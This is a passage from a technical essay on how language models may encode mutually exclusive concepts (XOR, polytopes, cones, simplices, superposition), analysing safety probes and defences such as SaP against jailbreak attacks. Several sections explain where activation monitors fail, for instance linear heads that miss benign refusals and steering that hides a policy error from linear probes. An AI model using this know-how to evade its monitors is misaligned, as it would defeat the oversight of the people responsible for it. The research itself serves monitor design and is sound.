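Lee and Kondor also tried this on the rule that a model should refuse a request if and only if it is harmful. A *policy error* is a harmful request that the model answers or a benign one that it refuses, so it is the XOR of "harmful" and "refused".

They gave Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts, each under two sets of instructions, one demanding strict safety and the other only helpfulness. This produced 2,000 records. Another language model judged whether each reply was a refusal. One linear probe read risk from the activations for the prompt, and a second read refusal from those for the reply. Both were nearly perfect, with scores of 0.999 and 0.992. The heads that combined them did less well:

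| Head on the two probe scores | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.906 | 0.863–0.946 |
| Full quadratic | 0.974 | 0.956–0.988 |
| Product | 0.976 | 0.959–0.989 |

The quadratic head is clearly better, but the linear head's score of 0.906 is surprisingly high for an XOR, probably because the four kinds of record were far from equally common. Suppose the probes output exactly 0 or 1 and the linear head subtracts the refusal score from the risk score.

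| Record | Policy error? | Risk − refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, answered | yes | 1 |
| Harmful, refused | no | 0 |
| Benign, answered | no | 0 |
| Benign, refused | yes | −1 |

This head ranks every harmful answer above every correct record and every benign refusal below every correct record, so its AUROC equals the share of errors that are harmful answers. That is 0.5 if the two kinds of error are equally common, and 0.91 if 91% of the errors are harmful answers, which is close to the 0.906 that Lee and Kondor measured. A head that adds the two scores can also do well if nearly all the correct records are of one kind. With real, graded scores, the AUROC would match these proportions less closely, but 0.906 suggests that one of the four kinds of record was rare.

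Refusals of benign prompts are the most likely candidate. In a separate experiment, Lee and Kondor gave 200 benign and 161 harmful prompts to two other models. Qwen-2.5-3B refused 0.5% of the benign prompts and answered 39.5% of the harmful ones, while Mistral-7B refused none of the benign prompts and answered 73.8% of the harmful ones. The strict instructions may have made Qwen-7B refuse more benign requests than these models did, but it probably still refused fewer benign requests than it answered harmful ones.

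A high AUROC can therefore hide a serious fault. The subtracting head gives benign refusals the lowest scores of all, so a monitor using it would miss nearly every one. Pairwise exclusion, however, forbids only harmful answers, which occupy a single corner that a linear head can separate from the rest when the scores are close to 0 or 1. The experiment supports nonlinear readouts for the exactly-one constraint, but it doesn't show that pairwise exclusion needs one.

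Nonlinear probes also add little when the target is a single concept. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) detected harmful prompts by adding terms of up to degree five to a linear probe. They measured F1, which combines missed detections and false alarms into one score out of 100. On four models of up to 30 billion parameters, the full polynomial scored 0.04 to 1.35 points higher than the linear probe. On Gemma-3-27B, F1 rose from 88.03 to 88.86. The gain in accuracy was larger for some categories of harm on some models, reaching 10%. If a linear boundary already separates most harmful prompts from the rest, a curved one can add little. By contrast, a linear probe for XOR is right at most 75% of the time on tidy data where all four combinations of two concepts are equally common.

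### Safe regions with flat sides

Another alternative to a single linear probe is to use several at once. A *polytope* is an intersection of half-spaces, each of which contributes one flat side, or *facet*. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) train a polytope to contain a model's safe activations. Their method, SaP (Safety Polytope), classifies an activation as unsafe if it lies on the wrong side of any facet.

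The training examples are labelled only "safe" or "unsafe". The loss penalises a safe example for every facet it violates or comes too close to violating. For each unsafe example, an algorithm selects one facet, and the loss penalises the example unless it violates that facet by a margin. During generation, if an activation leaves the polytope, SaP looks for the smallest change that brings it back inside, and the model continues from the changed activation.

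Chen and colleagues tested SaP against nine attacks, such as prompts containing a string of characters optimised to make the model comply. They trained on examples from the three most effective attacks, except one they reserved for testing, then measured the average success rate of each of the nine.

| Model | Attack success without SaP | With SaP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% |
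| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% |

The models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed. But the defended models, especially Ministral-8B, responded to many of the attacks with incoherent text, so a low attack success rate doesn't always mean that the model gave a sensible refusal.

A convex safe region cannot represent "not both", because any convex region that contains the allowed points (2, −1) and (−1, 2) also contains their midpoint (0.5, 0.5), which is a violation. Adding facets does not help. The violations fill the upper right quadrant, which is also convex, so a flat boundary can separate it from any convex safe region that contains no violations. The safe region then lies inside a single half-space that is already free of violations, such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, and further facets can only exclude more allowed points. The half-space x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 wrongly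 rejects both (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and every other half-space without violations rejects at least one of them.

Chen and colleagues justify the convex shape with a result about decision-making under constraints. If each constraint limits the average of some linear cost, any mixture of safe policies is also safe. The result applies to averages over a policy's whole behaviour, but a monitor checks each activation separately. A policy that produces (2, −1) or (−1, 2) on a coin toss never breaks "not both", although both coordinates of its average activation, (0.5, 0.5), are positive.

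SaP partly avoids the problem because its facets do not apply to the activations directly. A *concept encoder* first computes many linear readings and replaces the negative ones with zero, an operation called ReLU. The safe region is convex in the space of these new features, but it need not be convex in activation space. Three features are enough for "not both":

f₁ = ReLU(x₁), f₂ = ReLU(−x₁), f₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

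The combination f₁ − f₂ − f₃ always equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂, so the single facet f₁ − f₂ − f₃ ≤ 0 allows exactly the activations that obey the rule. The features are (2, 0, 3) at (2, −1) and (0, 1, 0) at (−1, 2), and the combination is −1 at both points. At their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), the features are (0.5, 0, 0) and the combination is 0.5, which violates the inequality. The facet can exclude the midpoint while allowing both ends because the midpoint's features are not the average of the features at the ends.

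Chen and colleagues compared SaP with and without the encoder on eight of the attacks. For Ministral-8B, average attack success was 51.5% without the encoder and 1.7% with it. For Qwen2-1.5B, the encoder made no significant difference. The Ministral result fits the view that safety needs a nonlinear readout, but the encoder also adds trainable parameters and encourages sparse features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the nonlinearity. The experiments also didn't test a rule that forbids only a combination of concepts.

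A more flexible readout can be a worse defence. An ordinary neural network with as many parameters as SaP classified the Llama2-7B examples more accurately (97.3% against 91.2%), but steering with it was less effective at stopping attacks than steering with the polytope.

### Cones and the shape of the unsafe region

A rule like "not both" is easier to represent if the simple shape encloses the violations instead of the safe activations. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) does this with cones. An activation is unsafe if it lies inside any cone and safe otherwise, so the safe region need not be convex. In the plane, a cone with its tip at the origin, its axis along (1, 1) and an angle of 45° on either side of the axis is exactly the upper right quarter, so one cone can represent "not both" without error. In higher dimensions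 the fit is only approximate, because a round cone also limits the coordinates unrelated to A or B, which the rule does not restrict.

Training tends to undo this advantage. If the axis points the wrong way, the optimiser widens the cone to include more unsafe examples, and a wide cone gives it little information about how to correct the axis. The angle can grow to 90°, making the cone a half-space. Uehara and colleagues prevent this by training the axis first, then the angle, then both together. On one model, this raised the accuracy for the worst category from 53.5% to at least 93%.

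They also studied how many flat facets a polytope needs. They trained a separate classifier for each of the 14 harm categories in the BeaverTails dataset, using features from a sparse autoencoder. On Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct, two facets were best for 12 of the 13 categories with reported results, and accuracies ranged from 94.9% to 99.0%. The smaller Qwen2-1.5B had needed between 5 and 25 facets with random starting directions and no autoencoder.

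Uehara and colleagues suggest that, because so few facets were needed, harm has a simple linear description in the autoencoder's feature space. But the autoencoder also uses ReLU, so two flat facets in its feature space can form a bent boundary in activation space. Their method chooses the number of facets by measuring how well the unsafe examples split into clusters. This measure requires at least two clusters, so the result doesn't show that one facet would have been too few. On Qwen2-1.5B, having few facets sometimes reduced accuracy. For harm involving children, accuracy was 83.3% with two facets and the autoencoder, compared with 93.1% with five facets and no autoencoder.

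The cones were no more accurate overall, with a best average of 96.7% on Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct, compared with 97.0% for the polytopes across the reported categories. Both were tested on examples similar to the training data, and Uehara and colleagues did not test either against attacks. The difference in shape might matter more for a rule about combinations, which the BeaverTails categories do not require.

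### Combinations that the network has already computed

The nonlinear step need not happen in the probe. An earlier layer could compute whether exactly one of two concepts holds and store the answer along a direction of its own, which a linear probe could then read. If the third coordinate stores the XOR of the first two, the four combinations of concepts become

(0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0)

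These are the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A plane can separate any group of its corners from the others, so linear probes can now read all 16 functions of the two concepts, including XOR.

Some networks do this when the task requires it. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) studied small transformers trained on a rule in which each new bit is the XOR of three neighbouring bits. The final readout was never right when applied after the first of the two layers, and always right when applied after the second. In one model, a neuron in the second layer had an average activation of 1.00 when the XOR was 1 and 0.00 when it was 0.

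It is less obvious that a language model would store the XOR of two unrelated concepts, and Marks ran an experiment expecting to show that it would not. He took true and false statements about where cities are, in plain and negated versions, and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then trained linear probes on activations from layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, taken at the full stop ending each statement.

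The probes could decode the speaker, whether the statement was negated, and whether it was true. They could also decode the XORs of these features with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, even the XOR of speaker and negation, which has no apparent use. Marks found the same for other unrelated pairs, such as whether the second-to-last word of a text was "true" or "false" and whether the last word was "banana" or "shed". After he subtracted the average activation of the plain statements from each plain statement, and did the same for the negated ones, linear probes could no longer decode negation but could still decode its XOR with the speaker, a result that matters for concept erasure.

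High dimensionality alone does not explain this. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still read the speaker and the negation, but they reached at most 75% accuracy on the XOR, which a linear probe can get by classifying three of the four combinations correctly. A commenter who tested a different model on Amazon reviews also reached only 75% on the XOR of speaker and sentiment, but over 90% on each separately. Another commenter passed artificial features through random networks and found that XORs became readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. So language models store some XORs that have no obvious use, but these tests do not show that they store all of them.

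A toy network suggests how this could happen as a by-product of other computation. *Compressed Computation* trained a single layer of ReLU neurons so that a linear readout could detect every pair of active inputs. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs, but the layer had only 1,000 neurons. Training gave each neuron a weight of roughly 0.1 or −0.25 for each input, in no apparent pattern. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups according to the signs of their two weights. Ignoring the other inputs and adding a constant of 0.05, their outputs are:

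| Inputs | Weights + + | Weights + − | Weights − + | Weights − − |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last groups, subtracting the middle two and multiplying the result by 4 gives "both". Adding the middle two, subtracting twice the last and multiplying the result by 6.67 gives XOR. The network was trained only for "both", but XOR can also be read linearly from the same neurons. In practice, other active inputs add noise to these outputs, and the larger weights needed for XOR amplify it.

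Stored XORs could also mislead other probes. For example, a harmfulness probe trained without fictional requests may rely partly on a stored XOR of "harmful" and "fictional", which gives the opposite answer on fiction. If the XOR direction varies as much as the harmfulness direction, the two cancel on fiction and the probe performs at chance. If the harmfulness direction varies twice as much, a probe that uses the difference between the class averages is still right on fiction, but its margin is 40% smaller than in training. Marks found that XORs varied less than the simple features in LLaMA-2-13B. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, though one trained on plain statements did not transfer as well to negated ones.

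Lee and Kondor's experiments leave open whether a language model stores XORs like "policy error". In the agreement test, they paired subjects and verbs from different sentences, so the model never processed the two words together and could not have computed whether they agreed. In the policy-error test, the model had processed both the request and its own reply, but the linear head received only the two probe scores. A linear probe trained on the full activations to detect policy errors might find a direction that those scores don't capture.

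Even if such a direction exists, a probe that relies on it works only on activations that occur in the data. Suppose the three coordinates record whether a request is harmful, whether the model refuses and whether there is a policy error. An answer to a harmful request is then at (1, 0, 1). Steering can move it to (1, 0, 0), where linear probes detect a harmful request but no refusal or error. A monitor that combines the first two coordinates nonlinearly would still detect the violation.

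## Do the simplices found in language models show encoded exclusion?

Finding "mammal", "bird" and "fish" at the corners of a simplex in a language model doesn't by itself show that the model has encoded that they exclude one another. A simplex does give mutually exclusive classes the widest margins, but any three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line. "French", "question" and "formal" would form one too, although a text can be all three.

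### How a category gets a vector

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied the last layer of a language model. This layer gives each possible next token a score w·x, where x is the activation and w is a fixed vector called the token's *unembedding*.

Earlier work by Park's group represented contrasts such as male and female as directions, using word pairs like "king" and "queen". "Animal" has no such counterpart. Also, a direction has no length, so it cannot mark the corner of a shape. To find a length, Park and colleagues require that adding an animal vector v to an activation make animal words more likely without changing the odds of "dog" against "cat", or of "bread" against "Tuesday".

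Adding v changes the log-odds between two tokens by v·(g₁ − g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are their unembeddings. This change must be zero for any two animals and for any two non-animals, so v has the same dot product with every animal token and a single lower one with every other token. Moving the origin makes the lower value zero, and the remaining gap determines the length of v. Animal tokens then project onto the tip of v and all other tokens onto its base.

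The prediction of a simplex assumes that the categories exclude one another and that, for any set of probabilities over them, some activation produces those probabilities. The model can then make "fish" more likely without changing the odds of "mammal" against "bird". No step along a line could do this, so the three vectors must form a triangle, where a step towards "fish" at right angles to the opposite side has this effect. The same argument extends to more categories.

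The proof therefore assumes exclusion rather than deriving it. The simplex arises because each category can be adjusted independently, which is equally possible for compatible concepts. Separate probes along these vectors would not exclude one another, because in the theory "mammal" and "bird" both contain the animal vector, and pushing an activation far enough along it makes both probes fire. At the output, the categories exclude each other only because softmax selects one token and no token is on both lists.

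Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, objects that Park and colleagues define a concept only by its list of words, and defines it by attributes instead. "Bird" is then the intersection of half-spaces such as "has feathers" and "lays eggs". This definition doesn't produce exclusion either. If the attribute directions are linearly independent, some point has every attribute of a bird and every attribute of a fish. No word has all those attributes, so the two concepts can be exclusive on the data, but they aren't exclusive across the whole representation space.

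### The WordNet test

Park and colleagues tested their theory with WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They used 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words each in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small Google model. For each category, they estimated a vector from 70% of the words and projected the remaining words onto it. The theory predicts a scaled projection of 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words. Held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembeddings among the words, the held-out average fell to about 0. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

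They also checked the effect of adding a vector that points from "plant" towards "animal". On average, this raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 and changed those of reptiles against mammals by only −0.06. These figures are calculated from the unembeddings, so they are the same for every text. The change for reptiles against mammals had a standard deviation of 1.2, so the odds changed by a factor of three or more for many individual pairs of a reptile and a mammal.

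These results are good evidence that the last layer represents category membership linearly. The evidence for simplices is weaker. Park and colleagues plotted words for several kinds of animal in three dimensions, and the words clustered around the corners of the predicted simplex. Their controls test the vectors and the angles between them, but don't test whether meaningless categories would also form a simplex.

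### What whitening does to any set of words

Before measuring angles, Park and colleagues *whiten* the unembeddings:

1. Subtract the average unembedding from each one, so that the cloud of tokens is centred on the origin.
2. Find the directions in which the cloud is wide or narrow.
3. Rescale those directions so that the cloud is equally wide in all of them.

Suppose a vocabulary has three words, at (−5, −1), (5, −1) and (0, 2), which average to zero. Whitening here means dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, 4.08 horizontally and 1.41 vertically. This gives (−1.22, −0.71), (1.22, −0.71) and (0, 1.41), so the long, flat triangle becomes equilateral. Whitening turns any k words that span k − 1 dimensions into a regular simplex, whatever the words mean.

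Gemma-2B represents about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so whitening cannot space them all equally. But random directions in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with cosines that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1/√2048, or about 0.02. Forming a simplex requires even less, only that no vector lie in the flat surface through the others. Six random vectors in this space practically always meet that condition.

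A critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, argues that the orthogonality occurs practically everywhere, including where it should not. The critics reran the analysis on emotion words and on nonsense categories made up of unrelated objects, and found much the same geometry. The nonsense categories formed simplices, and so did animal categories when random vectors replaced the trained unembeddings.

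Nested word lists can also produce the right angles that Park and colleagues predict between a parent category and the difference between child and parent. For example, six word vectors might be perpendicular to each other and have length 1, with the parent as the average of all six and the child as the average of any two. The dot product of child and parent is then 1/6, and so is that of the parent with itself, so the difference between child and parent is perpendicular to the parent. This holds even if the child's two words are unrelated in meaning, such as "sandwich" and "running".

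Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the team added some. In one, they estimated each category from a separate random 70% of its words, so that the child's list no longer lay wholly inside the parent's. The right angles remained with the real unembeddings but disappeared with shuffled ones, which supports the claim about hierarchy. On simplices, Park answered only that the contribution was to give concepts a length, and that words should gather at the corners but in practice scatter somewhat. This does not answer the objection that nonsense forms simplices too.

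Park also corrected the critics' plot of joy and sadness, which they had made without estimating a vector for joy. The cosine between the two vectors was 0.22, far from the −1 required for separate half-spaces to exclude each other everywhere.

Angles can be meaningful without whitening. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built 32 axes from pairs of opposites in the middle layers of Llama models. The angles between axes matched people's associations, and steering along one axis affected the others in proportion to their cosine with it. For example, steering "piano" toward "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call it soft. But each axis is the difference between two sets of words with opposite meanings, so "beautiful" and "ugly" point in opposite directions by construction, and their opposition isn't evidence of encoded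 exclusion.

Newer controls suggest that comparisons with shuffled labels are too easy to pass. According to *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026), clusters of tokens can look hundreds of times better separated than shuffled ones, but random points with the same overall spread reproduce this separation to within a factor of 1.1 to 1.75. The comparison with random points is strict, because the categories themselves help create the spread. Untrained models had about a tenth as much category structure, so training does add some.

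*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) found a simplex-like arrangement of languages in whitened space, with distances that reflected how similar the languages were. Random vectors would be about equally far apart, so the unequal distances carry information about similarity rather than exclusion. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) identifies word co-occurrence as a possible source of such geometry. Co-occurrence is a poor guide to exclusion because opposites such as "hot" and "cold" often appear in the same sentences.

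### Simplices of belief

In another line of research, the exclusion is known in advance. A *hidden Markov process* moves between hidden states and emits tokens. It is always in exactly one state, but an observer sees only the tokens. The observer's *belief* is a list of probabilities, one for each state. These probabilities add up to 1, so the belief is a point in a simplex with one corner per state.

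For example, a process might keep repeating a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who has seen nothing gives each of the three positions in the cycle a probability of 1/3, and this belief lies at the centre of a triangle. If the first token is 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit, so the random bit comes next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. This belief lies on an edge of the triangle. If the second token is also 1, that token must be the random bit, so the fixed 0 is certain to come next and the belief lies at a corner.

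In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on a three-state process for which the correct beliefs about the current state form a fractal inside the triangle. They used linear regression to predict these beliefs from the network's 64-dimensional activations, and the predictions reproduced the fractal. This also happened when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs, all the predictions collapsed to the centre.

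In a second process, different beliefs often led to the same prediction for the next token. Distances between activations still matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) far better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). But this structure appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined all the layers. It was no longer present in the last layer, the only one that Park and colleagues studied. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that recurrent networks also have linear belief geometry.

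Large language models can form such simplices for processes that appear only in a prompt. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 processes, 30 of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. In Qwen3.5-9B, a probe had 4,096 coefficients per state but only 1,000 training examples, so it could have fitted any labels during training. But the scores come from 4,000 positions not used for training, where probes trained on shuffled beliefs failed almost completely.

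Balcells and colleagues also intervened on the activations. The model's predictions stayed about as good as without intervention when they patched or steered the belief part of the activation to match the context, but became much worse when they substituted an unrelated point from the simplex. The model therefore uses the activation's position in the simplex to make predictions. Nobody has shown this for the animal categories.

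Even so, the probe supplies part of the exclusion. The beliefs that Shai and colleagues' regression learns to predict always add up to 1, and the regression includes a constant term, so its predictions add up to 1 for every activation, even a random one. If a state counts as present when its predicted probability exceeds one half, all three states can never be present at once. This is joint exclusion, as with the three probes 120° apart. Two states can still be present at once, as in (0.6, 0.6, −0.2), but that point lies outside the triangle. The network keeps its activations close to the triangle, so pairwise exclusion holds on the data.

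### Searching for belief simplices in ordinary text

Nobody knows in advance which hidden states underlie ordinary text. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched one layer of Gemma-2-9B for groups of sparse-autoencoder features whose combined activity fills a simplex. Thirteen groups qualified, as did three groups of randomly chosen features.

Such a simplex can be what Levinson calls a *tiling artifact*, in which each feature covers one part of a range and their mixture has no meaning. If the mixture matters, a point's position in the simplex should predict the next token better than any single feature. Five of the 13 real groups passed this test, and none of the three random groups did. This is weak evidence, because if five passes were assigned at random among the 16 groups, all three random groups would fail 29% of the time. Several compatible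 features could also predict better together than any one alone. Levinson acknowledges this as a possible explanation for the group with the strongest result.

One of the five seems to represent grammatical person, with corners for first, second and third. Steering towards a chosen corner produced matching text 42% of the time, the best score of any group. One of the random groups scored 36%, higher than every other real group. The second-person corner is also doubtful, because another language model classified text near it as second-person only 7% of the time, even without steering.

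### What a midpoint means

An activation halfway between "rabbit" and "dog" could mean both, neither, or uncertainty about which one it is. In a belief simplex it means uncertainty. Each state has a probability of one half, so the correct prediction is the average of the predictions for the two states.

If a network instead stores concepts as a sum of vectors, a for "rabbit" and b for "dog", then a + b contains both at full strength and the midpoint (a + b)/2 contains each at half strength. Activations for compatible concepts can lie anywhere in the parallelogram with corners 0 (neither concept), a, b and a + b, while those for mutually exclusive concepts stay within the triangle with corners 0, a and b. The midpoint is in both shapes, so activations there don't show whether the concepts are exclusive. Finding no activations around a + b would be evidence of exclusion on the data.

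In a model's last layer, averaging two activations gives a slightly different prediction from averaging the two predictions themselves. Suppose one activation gives three tokens probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, and another gives 1%, 98% and 1%. Averaging the predictions leaves the third token at 1%, but averaging the activations raises it to 4.8%, because this averages the scores that go into softmax. The midpoint activation therefore partly represents "neither of the first two tokens".

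A midpoint may also fall outside the region a model uses. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that a language model's beliefs about the parameters μ and σ lie on smooth, curved surfaces. Steering in a straight line caused unintended changes that steering along the surface avoided.

### Several choices at once

Most inputs involve several independent choices. A picture might show a rabbit, a dog or a bird, and the animal might be brown or white. A network can represent each choice with its own simplex and add one point from each simplex. The set of all such sums is their *Minkowski sum*. A triangle for the animal and a line segment for the colour give a triangular prism, whose six corners represent the six combinations of animal and colour.

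Ten independent choices among five options have 9,765,625 possible combinations. A single simplex with a corner for each combination would need 9,765,624 dimensions, but a separate simplex for each choice needs only 10 × 4 = 40 in total. Options exclude one another only within the same choice and combine freely across choices, as with separate groups of softmax scores.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, propose that the image model DINOv2 works this way. It splits an image into patches and computes an activation for each. A transformer's *attention heads* copy information between patches. Each head outputs a weighted average of vectors from the patches, with positive weights that add up to 1, so its output lies in their convex hull. The layer adds up its heads' outputs, so the total lies in a sum of convex hulls. However, the weights trade off between patches rather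 than concepts, so the mechanism doesn't guarantee that the corners of a hull are mutually exclusive concepts.

Fel and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. Mixtures of about ten landmark points reconstructed the activations for an image at least as well as a sparse autoencoder. Straight lines between activations left the region where the data lie, while paths through neighbouring activations stayed near it. The second result is expected, because those paths are made from data. A sum of convex sets is convex, so straight lines would also stay inside the region if activations filled the whole sum. Activations presumably fill only parts of the sum, which fits the proposal that only a few of the hulls contribute to any one activation.

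They also prove that the activations alone generally do not determine which simplices produced them. For example, a regular hexagon is both the sum of two triangles pointing in opposite directions and the sum of three line segments. The triangles imply two choices, each among three exclusive options, while the segments imply three choices, each between two. Telling these sets of exclusions apart requires more information, such as the output of each attention head.

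### Telling exclusion from accident

Controls that use random word lists, untrained networks or shuffled labels test whether a model has learned a category, not whether it has learned that two categories exclude each other. A better control would be a set of compatible concepts with word counts and frequencies similar to those of the exclusive concepts. If "French", "question" and "formal", which can all describe the same sentence, form as good a simplex as "mammal", "bird" and "fish", the simplex is not evidence of exclusion.

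Hidden Markov processes allow a cleaner comparison. One could train one network on a process with two switches that are never on together, which leaves three states (neither on, only the first, only the second), and another network on a process where both can be on. If the geometry reflects exclusion, the corner for "both on" should be empty in the first network and occupied in the second.

A causal test of exclusion would need to move activations out of the simplex, since replacing one valid belief with another shows only that the model uses beliefs. For example, a researcher could set the readings of two exclusive states to 0.6 each and the third to −0.2. If later layers brought the activation back to a valid belief, the network would be enforcing the exclusion even outside its data. If the output showed the effects of both states at once, the exclusion would hold only on the data.

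Unusual inputs can test this without editing activations. A text that switches between French and German within each sentence gives strong evidence for both languages. Its activations might stay on the edge between the French and German corners, as they would if they encoded a belief, or move out towards the sum of the two vectors.

Fel and colleagues report a test on inputs for DINOv2's "Elsewhere" features, which are active on the patches around an object but not on the object itself. When they removed the object from the image, the features were no longer active. This suggests that the features represent "the object is present, but not here", which excludes "the object is here". They note that the features may instead be evidence, spread over the surroundings, that the object is present.

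Finding a simplex does not show that a model encodes the safety rule against complying with harmful requests. A simplex with two corners is a segment, and any two distinct points form one. Adding a corner for "neither" gives a triangle, but exclusion would still require the fourth corner, "harmful and complies", to be empty, and it is not empty in the models that researchers have tested.

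## Does exclusion survive when features outnumber dimensions?

A language model probably represents far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so it can't give each concept its own axis. Superposition stores the extra features by letting their directions overlap, which works only if most features are absent at any moment. Mutually exclusive concepts, such as the possible languages of a text, suit it well because the presence of one means the others are absent. But the overlap can also make a network make errors on the combinations that a rule forbids.

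### Opposite directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in very small networks. The input x is a list of features. Each is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. If that probability is high, the features are *sparse*, meaning that few are active at once. The network multiplies the list by a matrix W, which gives an activation with fewer dimensions than there are features, and then tries to recover the list:

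recovered list = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Wᵀ reads each feature along the direction in which W stored it. The constants b can be negative, which pushes small errors below zero, and the ReLU then replaces negative results with zero.

Without the ReLU, a network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions, so it keeps the most important ones and drops the rest. With the ReLU, it does the same if the features are dense, but stores extra ones if they are sparse.

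The simplest case is two features in one dimension. The network can store them in opposite directions, as x₁ − x₂, and recover them as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

| Features | Activation | Recovered features |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 |

No activation makes both recovered features positive, so the readout enforces pairwise exclusion everywhere, as two opposite linear probes do. However, it can't distinguish "both" from "neither". If a network stored "the request is harmful" and "the model complies" only in this way, the activation would be the same with both features at full strength as with neither present.

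The two features in this experiment were independent, so they could occur together. Representing them as opposite directions worked well only because the features rarely occurred together. Finding two concepts at opposite ends of an axis is therefore not evidence that they are incompatible.

With 400 features and 30 dimensions, the networks used opposite pairs over a wide range of sparsity, but also triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. A triangle encodes joint exclusion, like the three probes 120° apart. When two of its features are active at full strength, each has a reading of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, but when all three are, every reading is zero. More generally, if n features point to the corners of a simplex and j of them are active at full strength, each active feature has a reading of (n − j)/(n − 1). Any n − 1 features can register together, but all n cannot. This joint exclusion takes n − 1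 dimensions, the fewest that Helly's theorem allows, and it again arises among features that are free to occur together.

In a pentagon, each feature adds 0.31 to the readings of its two neighbours, so the readout needs a threshold of about that size. If the first and third features are active at full strength, each reads only 0.19, and the readout misses both. The second feature, which lies between them, reads 0.62, so the readout counts it as active although it is absent.

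Elhage and colleagues also varied which features occurred together. Networks tended to store features that always occurred together in perpendicular directions. With less room, they placed them side by side, and with even less, they merged them into one. When only one feature of a group could be active at a time, the group's directions tended to overlap, and especially to point away from each other. The active feature then pushes the readings of the others below zero, and the ReLU removes this error by setting them to zero.

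Exclusion in the training data can therefore shape the geometry. But training on such data doesn't reward keeping the forbidden combination readable, because the network never has to recover that combination. Elhage and colleagues also suspect that the neat shapes are partly specific to their toy model.

### Interference that helps

Real features are correlated in more complicated ways. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network to store which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage from Wikipedia. They found that *interference*, the effect of other active features on a reading, often improved the reading. For example, "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", which is usually right because the two words tend to occur together.

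Recovering "Beatles" depended heavily on such help. When it was the only word in the input, the network barely recovered it. In 81% of the held-out passages that contained it, the other words improved the recovery. When related words occurred without "Beatles", the negative constant and the ReLU suppressed the false positive. The filtering that Elhage and colleagues described therefore still matters, but the network also uses interference.

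Narrow layers and a penalty on large weights both encourage this. Storing d features so that each can be read alone requires squared weights that sum to about d, whereas the sum is only m, which can be far less, if the network stores just the m main patterns of correlation. In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues used 12 features whose correlations formed a circle. The network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and in opposite pairs when it had six to ten.

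The months of the year also formed a circle in the network trained on Wikipedia. A linear decoder recovered them well (R² = 0.98), although no two of their directions were perpendicular. But months are not mutually exclusive in this data, because one passage can mention several. The circle reflects how often months occur together, and January occurs with February more often than with August.

Correlated concepts are a particular problem for safety monitors. Harmful requests usually lead to refusals, so a network might store harmfulness and refusal in similar directions. Harmfulness would then raise the monitor's refusal reading, and the monitor could misclassify a harmful request that the model answered as one it refused. This correlation might help explain why the two directions in *HARC* lie close together around layer 12, though there are other possible causes.

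Some geometry does not depend on correlation. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another, using each pair of cities only once. A linear probe could then read the coordinates of cities it had not been trained on from their vectors (R² = 0.98). The network stores each coordinate as a quantity, and the probe reads a single value for it from each vector. No vector can therefore satisfy two concepts defined as separate ranges of that value, such as "north of 45°" and "south of 35°", however many other features the network stores.

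### How many dimensions linear reading takes

Garg and colleagues calculated how many features superposition can hold if linear probes must read them. Suppose there are m features with strengths zᵢ between −1 and 1, and at most k of them are non-zero. If the storage vectors are aⱼ, the probe bᵢ gives

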